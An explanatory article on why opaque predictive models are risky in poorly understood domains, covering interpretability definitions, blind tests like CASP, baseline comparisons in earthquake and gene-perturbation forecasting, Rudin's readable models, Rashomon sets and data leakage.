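# Interpretability Limits of Opaque Predictive Models in Poorly Understood Domains

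## When neither the model nor the domain is understood

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its inputs to its prediction. A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, such as a score that adds two points for high blood pressure and one for smoking. An opaque model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access to its parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes. Most of the large learned models that now forecast storms, flag disease and estimate gene activity are opaque.

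An opaque model is often tolerable when its operator, the person or organisation that uses the predictions and answers for the result, understands the domain. A dermatologist, for example, can disagree with an opaque model about a mole because she knows about moles. Problems arise when the operator cannot understand the model and also lacks a domain theory, meaning knowledge, independent of the model, of why outcomes in the field happen.

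### How a model gets its score

Developers usually build a predictive model from examples whose answers they already have, such as past patients and their diagnoses. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the procedure for neural networks, the family to which many opaque models belong. The developers first choose an architecture, a layout of many small connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output counts in the next, and each full set of weights *w* gives a different prediction function *f*. A loss function then measures how far the predictions fall from the true answers. A common choice is the squared error, here averaged over *n* training examples:

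$$L(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i-f_w(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

In this formula, *x* is the input for an example and *y* is its true answer. An algorithm repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, without anyone having to explain why the answers are what they are.

A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will predict new cases well, since a network with enough weights can fit the noise in those examples. Developers therefore test the model on held-out data, which comes from the same source but was not used in training. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalls a 1970s project for the US Environmental Protection Agency to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into. He split a database of 30,000 compounds at random, built the model on 25,000 and kept 5,000 for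 the test. The model was right for 95% of compounds with chlorine and 95% of those without.

Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a model that always predicts "healthy" is right 99% of the time. Medical studies often report the AUROC instead, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect; at 0.8, the model orders eight in ten such pairs correctly. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a model that ranks well can still raise more false alarms than users will tolerate once the operator chooses a score at which to act. Another of Breiman's projects, an attempt to forecast Los Angeles ozone twelve hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables, failed because of false alarms. He built that model on five years of readings and tested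 it on the next two.

A random split like the one in the chlorine project cannot reveal the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which people use it. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a network that told melanoma from harmless moles better than dermatologists did on new images, but was accurate only on white skin because of bias in its training data. Such gaps are harder to spot with foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. A hospital that adapts one may not know what was in the original training data, so it cannot tell how far its own patient data differ from it or whether its test cases were included.

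### Opacity that survives full access

People call models black boxes for very different reasons. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) cites three that Burrell distinguished in 2016: secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and scale. Its example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The program's owner keeps it closed, though its documentation suggests that the calculation is not complicated. Publishing the program would remove the secrecy, and an operator who lacks expertise can hire a statistician.

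Neither remedy addresses opacity that comes from a model's scale. Breiman gave decision trees, which make predictions through a branching sequence of simple questions, an A+ for interpretability. He gave an F to his random forests, which grow 50 or 100 such trees with some randomness in each and let them vote. Each tree can be inspected, but nobody can follow how a hundred of them together produce a prediction. With neural networks, the training is also hard to understand. Stein and Raidl argue that even designers with full access do not fully understand how a network learned, because the result depends sensitively on the starting weights and the training data, and because each change to the weights affects the next. Removing those properties would change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be unavoidable.

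Much of the current debate goes back to Breiman's essay and to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Breiman divided statistics into two cultures. The first, which he estimated included about 98% of statisticians, assumed a form for the process behind the data, such as a linear equation, and drew conclusions from its coefficients. The second treated the process as unknown and judged an algorithm by its predictions. Breiman sided with the second and advised colleagues to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

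Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, and essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Boge and Grünke later added the limiting case of a process whose relevant elements no one can know. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that these definitions depend on what counts as an element. A scientist can know every element of a simulation divided into a few large stages, but if the elements are single additions, it is doubtful that each one is epistemically relevant. He prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

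Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps of the process before the decision is due. This definition probably suits an operator best, because a complete printout of a billion multiplications doesn't help someone who must decide how to treat a patient today.

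### Four combinations of model and domain

How much opacity costs depends on what people know about the subject without the model.

| | Understood domain | Poorly understood domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable model** | Decision tree that detects chlorine from mass spectra | Decision tree that analyses delay in Colorado criminal courts |
| **Opaque model** | Neural network that detects melanoma from photographs | Neural network that infers sexual orientation from faces |

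Breiman's chlorine tree drew on existing chemistry. He researched the hallmarks of chlorine in a mass spectrum and turned them into 1,500 yes–no questions for the tree to use. A chemist could follow the tree and tell whether a branch made chemical sense.

No comparable theory explains why criminal trials are delayed. Breiman fitted a decision tree to Colorado's court records and showed it to the state's judges. One branch separated out District N, where cases took longer, and he overheard a judge say he had known that the people there "were dragging their feet". The judge could at least see the branch and compare it with his own experience, but he could have been wrong about the reason, since a heavier caseload in District N would have produced the same branch.

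Sullivan compares two neural networks, one that detects melanoma and one that predicts sexual orientation from faces. She notes that they were built with roughly the same method, so they are about equally opaque. Doctors already judge moles by eye, and appearance is the leading reason to intervene, so there is independent medical support for the kind of pattern the melanoma network picks up. The face network has no such support. Wang and Kosinski trained it on photographs of gay and heterosexual people and offered the result as evidence for a hormonal theory of how sexual orientation arises. Whether facial shape carries information about sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and the network's accuracy on photographs cannot settle the question, because the two groups may also differ in grooming or pose.

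The networks differ in what Sullivan calls "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting a model to its subject. Sullivan adds that the more harm a mistaken conclusion would do, the more such evidence we should require. The face network needs strong evidence because racists and eugenicists used earlier theories that inferred character from faces.

An operator using an opaque model in a poorly understood domain loses the means of noticing mistakes in its predictions or explanations. A dermatologist would object at once if the melanoma network called a textbook melanoma harmless, or if an explanation attributed its answer to the colour of the tablecloth. An operator without a domain theory cannot tell a wrong prediction from a surprising true one, and may mistake an absurd explanation for a discovery. Critics call the accumulation of answers accepted this way intellectual debt.

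Neuroscience seems to be moving into this position. Researchers now train networks on recordings of brain activity, and The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* complains that people who could not understand the brain now cannot understand the model of it either. Doboszewski and Elder describe a related problem in astronomy, where some proposed uses of machine learning for black hole images rely on simulations of hot plasma in strong gravity. Physicists do not fully understand why those simulations succeed or fail for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and a learned model would inherit any error in them.

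### A check that needs no theory

A model's predictions can sometimes be checked even when there is no theory of the domain. AlphaFold, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The network is opaque, and biologists have no general principle of how proteins fold, so, as *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) points out, there is no theory to compare its outputs with. Laboratories can still measure the shape without such a theory. This takes time and money, but the answer comes sooner than it would for a forecast of who will fall ill in ten years.

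A contest called CASP has run such comparisons every two years since 1994. Entrants predict structures whose measurements are not yet public, and independent assessors score the entries. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that the median of the best scores for single proteins passed 90 out of 100 in 2020, when AlphaFold2 entered. It has barely moved since, probably because experimental error now limits the scores. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a Chinese team that combined several prediction engines took first place in multiple categories in the seventeenth round, in Rome.

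Blind tests also show where a method stops working. In 2024, almost all blind predictions of RNA structure were poor unless a related structure was available to copy, and deep learning did no better than older techniques. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the small number of known RNA structures.

The reliability of individual parts of a prediction can also be measured. AlphaFold gives a confidence value for each residue (amino acid) in a protein chain. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) found a median error of 0.6 ångström, roughly half the width of an atom, for residues with very high confidence, but 10% of those residues were off by more than 2 ångström. By comparison, pairs of crystals of the same protein differ by a median of 0.3 ångström. Terwilliger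 and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". *AlphaFold two years on* describes another test by Terwilliger's group, in which the predictions were close enough to serve as starting models for 208 of 215 crystal structures. The same technique had probably failed on most of those structures with earlier starting models.

These results do not apply equally to every protein. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* calls the prediction of simple folds nearly solved, but mainly for proteins with at least a distant relative among known structures, and advises caution with truly novel ones. Predicting the structures of such novel proteins is an example of distribution shift. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predicted structures, and most scientists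 who use them take them at face value. Many of these predictions could be checked, but very few are. For the rest, an operator has the confidence values and the model's record on other proteins.

Some philosophers hold that a good enough track record alone justifies relying on an opaque method. Doboszewski and Elder take the stricter view that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods independently check the results. Where that condition holds, they see little need to make the method interpretable.

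### A forecast, a guide to action, or knowledge

Breiman named two goals of data analysis, predicting outcomes and learning how nature works. Operators often have a third, deciding what to do. His ozone project shows how much these three goals differ.

Forecasting whether tomorrow's ozone will be high needs evidence from the model's record on new days, in conditions like those of actual use. Breiman's two test years provided such a record, and the model failed on them.

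At the highest alert level, officials directed government workers not to drive to work. Even with an excellent forecasting model, they could not have determined whether this lowered ozone, because the data included a wide range of weather but weekday traffic varied by only a few percent. Guiding action requires evidence from cases in which someone changed the factor in question, ideally in a trial.

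Understanding how the domain works is a separate kind of knowledge. Scientists knew that ozone forms when sunlight acts on exhaust gases trapped under a layer of air. Showing that a model contains such knowledge requires evidence that it has captured a mechanism and that the mechanism is real. A model can forecast accurately without either. In an experiment described in The Transmitter, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions very accurately, but when they adapted it to output gravitational forces, the results were nonsense, with a different law of gravity for each subset of the data. Such a model can predict where a planet will be but is no use for sending a rocket to the moon.

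*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that opacity impairs scientists' control for some goals, especially explanation, but not for others. Sullivan similarly holds that the evidence needed depends on the aim. Agreement among several models may be enough to establish a strong correlation, but a causal claim requires empirical research outside the model.

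A check on an opaque model should therefore be judged against all three uses (prediction, decisions and explanation), because passing it for one use can leave the others untested. AlphaFold's accuracy at predicting protein structures has been measured, but drug developers who rely on those structures still test the resulting molecules in the laboratory, and the structures have not yet led anyone to a principle of protein folding.

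## Comparing the model with a simple or readable one

An operator considering an opaque model should first find out whether a simpler one would do the job. This requires past cases with known answers, but no theory of the domain. The simple method's score is a baseline that the opaque model has to beat to justify its complexity. The method can be as crude as always predicting the average, or it can be a readable model such as a points score. If a readable model ties with the opaque one, the operator can use a calculation that people can follow without losing accuracy. If it does worse, the difference shows how much accuracy the operator would give up by choosing it.

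Researchers often don't compare their model with a simpler one. *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reviewed 77 articles that used neural networks to predict earthquakes. Nearly all of them claimed good results, but only 47% compared the network with any baseline.

### What makes a comparison fair

Both models should be trained on the same data and tested on the same held-out data. When events unfold over time, the test period should come after the training period. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) criticises a popular Japanese earthquake benchmark for breaking this rule. The benchmark split the record into month-long segments and assigned them alternately to training and testing. Earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, so training on one month gave a model indirect information about the month before, which was in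 the test set. The benchmark also excluded the period containing the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as an outlier, although large earthquakes are the ones that forecasters most need to get right.

The baseline should also be built with care. Of the earthquake articles that included a baseline, 22% used something like randomised data or the assumption that earthquakes strike independently of each other. Seismologists have long known that earthquakes cluster, so a network can beat a baseline that assumes independence without having found anything new. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a network that forecast weekly earthquake counts on a map grid beat a linear baseline. Giving the baseline a separate constant for each grid cell was enough to remove the network's advantage, because the constants accounted for some places having more earthquakes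 than others.

The score should be one that an average guess cannot satisfy. For numerical outcomes, a common choice is R²:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here *y* is the true outcome for a test case, *ŷ* is the prediction, and *ȳ* is the average outcome in the training data. Predicting the average every time scores 0, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than the average scores below 0. Raw error figures lack these reference points. If an experiment changes 200 of a cell's 20,000 genes, a prediction that nothing changes will have a small error but be useless.

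Test sets also have to be large enough that a difference between the models' scores is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the highest scores in Mignan and Broccardo's review came from tests with fewer than ten cases.

### The aftershock network and a two-parameter rival

In 2018, DeVries and colleagues published a neural network that forecast where aftershocks of a large earthquake would occur. They divided the area around each earthquake into cells. For each cell, the network received 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock, and it estimated the chance that the cell would contain at least one aftershock. The network had six layers of 50 units each and 13,451 parameters. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, the standard physical criterion.

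Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reproduced that score and then matched it with a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Their version had one input, the sum of the absolute stress changes, and two parameters. They then dropped stress altogether, because nobody measures it directly and estimating it takes several assumptions about the rock. Instead they used the distance *r* from the cell to the rupture and the average slip *d*, which is how far the two sides of the fault moved past each other, both in metres:

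$$\Pr(\text{aftershock})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(10.18-2.32\log_{10} r+1.16\log_{10} d)}}$$

| Model | Inputs | Fitted parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb stress | Estimated stress change | Not applicable | 0.58 |
| Deep network | 12 stress values | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | Sum of absolute stress changes | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | Distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

The last of these models is easy to read. In it, aftershocks become less likely with distance and more likely with slip. For an earthquake with one metre of slip, it gives a probability of 0.71 at 10 kilometres and 0.20 at 100 kilometres.

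The models trained on a sample balanced between cells with and without aftershocks, so these outputs don't match real-world frequencies. Among the test cells to which the deep network gave a probability above 0.5, only 5.4% had an aftershock, and the logistic regressions did no better. The AUROC, which was 0.85, doesn't measure this rate. The comparison therefore showed that the network was unnecessary, but not that the simple formula was good enough to act on.

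It also didn't show that no network could do better. Seismologists now use a harder baseline called ETAS (Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence), on which government agencies in several countries base their forecasts. In its simplest form, it gives the rate of earthquakes at time *t* as

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_j<t}k(m_j)\,g(t-t_j)$$

The constant μ is a background rate. Each past earthquake *j* adds an amount *k* that grows with its magnitude *m*, and *g* makes that contribution fade over time. The full version also spreads the contribution over the surrounding area, and has nine parameters in the form Stockman and colleagues used. They tested five neural networks against it on Californian records, and none did better, although the networks' developers had all earlier reported good results on earthquakes.

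Two models from 2026 have done better. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) presents QuakeGen, which generates maps of future aftershocks the way image generators produce pictures. Zhu tested it on 80 large earthquakes from 2024 and 2025, all later than its training data, and compared it with the model behind the US Geological Survey's (USGS) public forecasts. QuakeGen and the USGS model forecast the number of aftershocks in the first three hours about equally well, but QuakeGen was much better at forecasting their locations, giving roughly four times as much probability to the places where they occurred. The USGS model forecasts a roughly circular area around the earthquake, whereas real aftershocks follow the fault.

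This comparison wasn't entirely fair, because QuakeGen also used 32 days of earthquakes from before the main one, which the official model cannot use. Zhu's second test is fairer because he gave QuakeGen and ETAS the same records from two parts of southern California and tuned ETAS separately to each. QuakeGen still did better, but by a margin Zhu calls modest.

*Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that takes quantities computed by ETAS as inputs. On an Italian sequence from 2016 and 2017, this combined model forecast the timing of earthquakes better than either ETAS or a network alone, as long as small earthquakes stayed in the record. It did not consistently improve forecasts of their size. An operator therefore has some reason to prefer an opaque model for forecasting where and when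 aftershocks will occur, but not how large they will be.

### Foundation models against averages in biology

Biologists have run many such comparisons on gene perturbations, experiments that raise or lower the activity of a gene and measure how the cell's other genes respond. There are far too many combinations of genes to test in the laboratory, so a model that predicted the results would be valuable. Several research groups have trained foundation models on measurements from millions of cells and adapted them to this task. Reviewing the evidence in *AI for Biologists*, Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) conclude that simple linear models, and even predicting the average of the training data, match or outperform these foundation models.

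Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. One of their datasets covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes whose activity researchers had raised. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The baseline simply added the two separate effects together:

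$$\hat y_{AB}=y_A+y_B-y_{\text{control}}$$

Here *y* is the activity of the cell's genes after raising gene A's activity, after raising gene B's, or in untreated control cells. This baseline uses no data on gene pairs. Across five random splits, every deep model had a substantially larger error than the baseline.

The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are the main reason to want a complex model here. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 of them among 124,000 possible cases. None of the deep models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts the same activity as in untreated cells. (That baseline does imply an interaction wherever the sum of the separate effects is large.)

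They also used three more datasets to test predictions for genes whose perturbations were not in the training data. No deep model consistently predicted better than the average response in the training data. The best method was a linear model trained on perturbations in another type of cell, so the right kind of data seems to have mattered more than the complexity of the model. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, likewise found that simple averages performed about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

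Cai and colleagues suggest that this is because most of these models learn by filling in hidden parts of a measurement, which favours learning which genes are active together rather than which gene affects which. The review reports similar results for other tasks. A logistic regression rivalled one foundation model, scBERT, on the task its developers had reported. Most of 21 RNA models predicted RNA structure no better than a simple encoding of the sequence once testers had removed close relatives of the training examples.

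Other researchers blame the metrics. *Diversity by Design*, by Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), describes two ways common metrics reward an average guess. First, the untreated cells sometimes differ from all the treated ones in the same way, perhaps because of how the laboratory handled them. Every perturbation then seems to have a similar effect, which the average captures. Second, when a perturbation affects only a few genes, an error measure that weights all genes equally mostly reflects the genes that did not change.

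*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a follow-up by Miller, Mejia and colleagues, tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets. A useful metric should give a low score to an uninformative guess and a high score to a known good answer. Mean squared error often failed this test, as did the correlation between predicted and observed changes from the control. Weighted and rank-based metrics did better. On these, the deep models beat the average, the untreated control and the linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one. Scientific Computing World's *Shift Bioscience publishes improved calibration framework for genetic perturbation modeling* attributes the framework to Shift Bioscience, which works on AI models of cells and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

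The objection is serious. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried several metrics, but their two main ones are of the kind that Miller and colleagues found unreliable. But some of their evidence doesn't depend on those metrics. For most genes, the predictions of three foundation models did not vary with the perturbation. Such a model can't help anyone choose which gene to target, however its error is calculated.

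*Where Simple Baselines Fail* may explain part of the disagreement. Simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of the evaluations it examined across nine datasets, so an overall score mixes cases where a complex model adds nothing with cases where it might help. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, another review, says "the jury is still out" and advises choosing metrics to suit the intended application. A company looking for drug targets, for example, should care whether a model ranks the strongest candidates first. Until a model beats the additive and average baselines on a test of that kind, its size and training data are not reasons to rely on it.

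### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use a readable model from the start for high-stakes decisions. She rejects the common belief that a model must be opaque to be accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data are a table of meaningful quantities, such as age, income and number of arrests.

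Her best-known example is a list of three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as the courts' COMPAS program, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by searching for the rule list *f* that minimises

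$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules in it. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS finds the best list in under a minute by using mathematical shortcuts, since checking every possible list would take far too long.

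Readability has practical benefits beyond letting people see the rules. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Data entry mistakes also matter more when there are many inputs. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A readable model can also help its developers improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results exposed problems in the data, and fixing them led to much larger gains.

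The three rules show that courts don't need a secret model like COMPAS. But because COMPAS is probably not complicated, they don't show that a readable model can match a large neural network. The credit-scoring company FICO provided a better test in 2018, when it ran a competition to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a readable model, which was as accurate as the opaque ones and won a prize.

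A well-known argument for readable models comes from research on pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that made these patients low-risk.

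The researchers decided not to use the neural network because, although they could have corrected for asthma, they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it contained. In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and his colleagues fitted a readable model to the same data. This model adds up a separate curve for each variable and for some pairs of variables. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It showed the asthma pattern, along with similar ones for heart disease and chest pain, and doctors could edit or remove the curves they did not trust.

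Testing on held-out patients would not have caught the asthma problem, because those patients had received the same extra care and the rule predicted their risk of death correctly. The rule became dangerous only when someone planned to use its forecasts to guide treatment.

### Why a readable model often exists

Rudin's explanation for these ties concerns the data and does not assume that nature is simple. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

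$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\varepsilon\}$$

In this definition, 𝓕 is the collection of models under consideration, *L* measures error, *f\** is the best model and ε is the extra error the operator will accept. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Breiman used it in his 2001 essay to describe how very different models can fit the same data about equally well. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may have almost the same error.

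A limited amount of data can't distinguish between all the possible models, so many of them score similarly. If this set of models, called the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains some that a simple model can approximate closely, and the simple model is then nearly as accurate. Very different algorithms often get similar scores on the same data, which suggests that large Rashomon sets are common.

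This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The set may be small when data are plentiful and the patterns are intricate. Even when the set contains a readable model, finding it can be computationally very hard. An operator can estimate whether the search is worthwhile by training several different kinds of model. If they all score about the same, a readable model can probably match them.

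A large Rashomon set also makes it harder to learn about the domain from any one model. If thousands of models fit equally well, they may rely on different variables and give different predictions for the same person. A readable model from the set makes it clear how its predictions are produced, but the data provide little reason to favour its explanation over the others. The three arrest rules, for instance, use age and prior offences, but an equally accurate list might have used other variables correlated with them, so the rules don't show that age and prior offences cause crime.

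### Readable rules in a field without theory

Doctors noticed the problem with the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. A rule that a high level of some little-studied protein lowers the risk of death could have had the same flaw, if doctors treated those patients more intensively for some other reason. People could have read that rule, but they would have had no grounds to object to it.

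Readers can also make the opposite mistake of removing every rule that looks odd. In a poorly understood domain many true rules look odd, so they will remove some true ones. Readers may also accept a familiar-looking rule too easily, as the Colorado judge did with the claim that officials in District N were stalling.

Rudin also acknowledges that building a readable model takes domain expertise, both to choose meaningful inputs and to decide what counts as readable in that field. That expertise is easier to find for bail decisions than for gene activity, where researchers measure nearly 20,000 genes and do not know what many of them do. When a short formula uses poorly understood quantities, people can do the arithmetic, but the formula is not readable in any other sense.

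Even so, a readable model can give an operator who doesn't understand the domain a specific question to investigate. For example, a hospital could ask a specialist or check its own records to find out whether a protein really protects patients or whether patients with that protein get different treatment. With an opaque model, the operator may not even know that the prediction depends on the protein. A readable model also makes it easier to spot a shortcut, a pattern that holds in the collected data but not elsewhere, at least when the variable involved has a recognisable name.

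### Where opaque models win

Rudin limits her claim about equal accuracy to data with meaningful features. A single pixel means very little, and she accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in recognising images. She hopes to make such networks more readable without losing accuracy. One design labels a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a typical sparrow. It is nearly as accurate as the opaque network it is based on. A person can see which examples the network used, but not how it determined that two heads were alike.

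In protein structure prediction, no readable model comes near AlphaFold's accuracy. Opaque models also clearly do better in weather forecasting. Zhu notes that generative models now produce sets of forecasts that are more accurate than the best conventional ones. GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat the leading European system on 97% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time, though rare storms are a harder test. The European system isn't readable either, because its simulation is too large for a person to work through by hand, but people wrote its equations from known physics.

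Weather forecasting and protein prediction would lose a lot of accuracy if they used only readable models. Both fields have good independent checks on opaque models, because forecasters can compare their predictions with the weather that follows and laboratories can test protein predictions. Meteorologists can also use a strong domain theory to question a strange forecast. An operator in a field with neither kind of check cannot assume that opaque models will succeed there too, and should ask for evidence of a similar gain in accuracy over a readable model on the task in question.

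### When no method predicts well

Sometimes every model fails. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers had collected nearly 13,000 variables on these families by the time the children were nine. The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They scored every team on the same held-out data.

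Many of the 160 teams that entered used complex machine learning methods. The best models had an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A baseline model with four variables chosen by a social scientist did almost as well. Three of the variables described the mother when the child was born, and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured at age nine.

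It isn't clear from the result why prediction failed. The survey may have missed things that matter, 4,000 families may be too few, or much of what happens to a child between nine and 15 may depend on events that nobody could foresee. An agency that looked only at the ranking of the models might have started using the best one. Its R² shows that even this model was closer to guessing the average than to predicting what happened, which is a reason to use neither it nor the baseline for decisions about individual children.

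## Checking whether the model relies on accidents of its data

A model can beat every baseline in a fair comparison only because of an accident in how people gathered the data. A held-out test will not expose the accident, because the test cases come from the same source and have the same flaw. Other checks can expose it, and most need only data and computing time. Deciding what to check for is harder, because it requires some idea of what might have gone wrong.

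### Three faults that a held-out test misses

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Suppose a model for predicting infections has antibiotic orders among its inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model can score well by predicting infection wherever doctors already suspected one. The survey collected reviews of errors from 17 fields, and every review reported leakage. The errors affected 329 papers in all, which the survey treats as a lower bound.

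A shortcut can involve a legitimate input. An X-ray may show the style of lettering that one hospital prints on its images, and if that hospital treats sicker patients, the lettering predicts illness. The prediction fails when the model is used at a hospital with different lettering.

Underspecification means that the data and the test don't determine which of many models to use, so models with equal test scores can behave differently in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It is a drawback of a large Rashomon set, since some of the equally accurate models may rely on shortcuts, and we can't tell which from their test scores.

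An operator can look for underspecification by training several copies of a model with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, neither of which should matter to the answer. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, compared five such copies of a protein language model, a network trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They scored each protein by

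$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where *n* is the number of amino acids and *p* is the probability the model gives to the actual amino acid at each position. A lower score means that the model treats the protein as more plausible. For about 10% of the proteins in a standard benchmark, the copies' scores differed by more than 0.5. One protein, Mafg, scored 1.1 with one copy and 2.3 with another, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 0.33 and 0.10 per amino acid. Anyone using a single copy would have had no hint of this. Agreement between copies would be weaker evidence, though, because five networks trained on the same data can all pick up the same shortcut.

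### A model that recognises only the hospital

Suppose hospitals A and B each send 1,000 patients. Half of the patients from A are ill, but only 5% of those from B are. A model has learned to detect a mark that identifies the hospital, and it gives every patient from A the same high score and every patient from B the same low score. To calculate its AUROC, we pair each of the 550 ill patients with each of the 1,450 healthy ones and find the share of pairs in which the ill patient scores higher, counting each tie as half.

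| Ill patient | Healthy patient | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | From B | 475,000 | 1 |
| From A | From A | 250,000 | ½ |
| From B | From B | 47,500 | ½ |
| From B | From A | 25,000 | 0 |

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{475{,}000+\tfrac12(250{,}000+47{,}500)}{797{,}500}\approx 0.78$$

Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUROC is 0.50. A random held-out test set would contain the same mix of patients, so the AUROC on it would also be about 0.78.

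The pooled score is correct in a limited sense, since a patient from A is more likely to be ill. But the model doesn't help a doctor at A decide which of her patients to examine first. The operator can guard against this by comparing the model with a baseline that uses only the hospital's name, and by asking for the score within each hospital as well as the pooled one.

### Splitting by site, time and family

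Scoring each hospital separately is the simplest version of a more general check, in which the tester keeps whole groups of cases together instead of splitting cases at random. The tester might train the model on some hospitals and test it on another, or train it on earlier years and test it on later ones. In biology, the groups are often families of related proteins or RNA molecules, as in the comparison of 21 RNA models described earlier.

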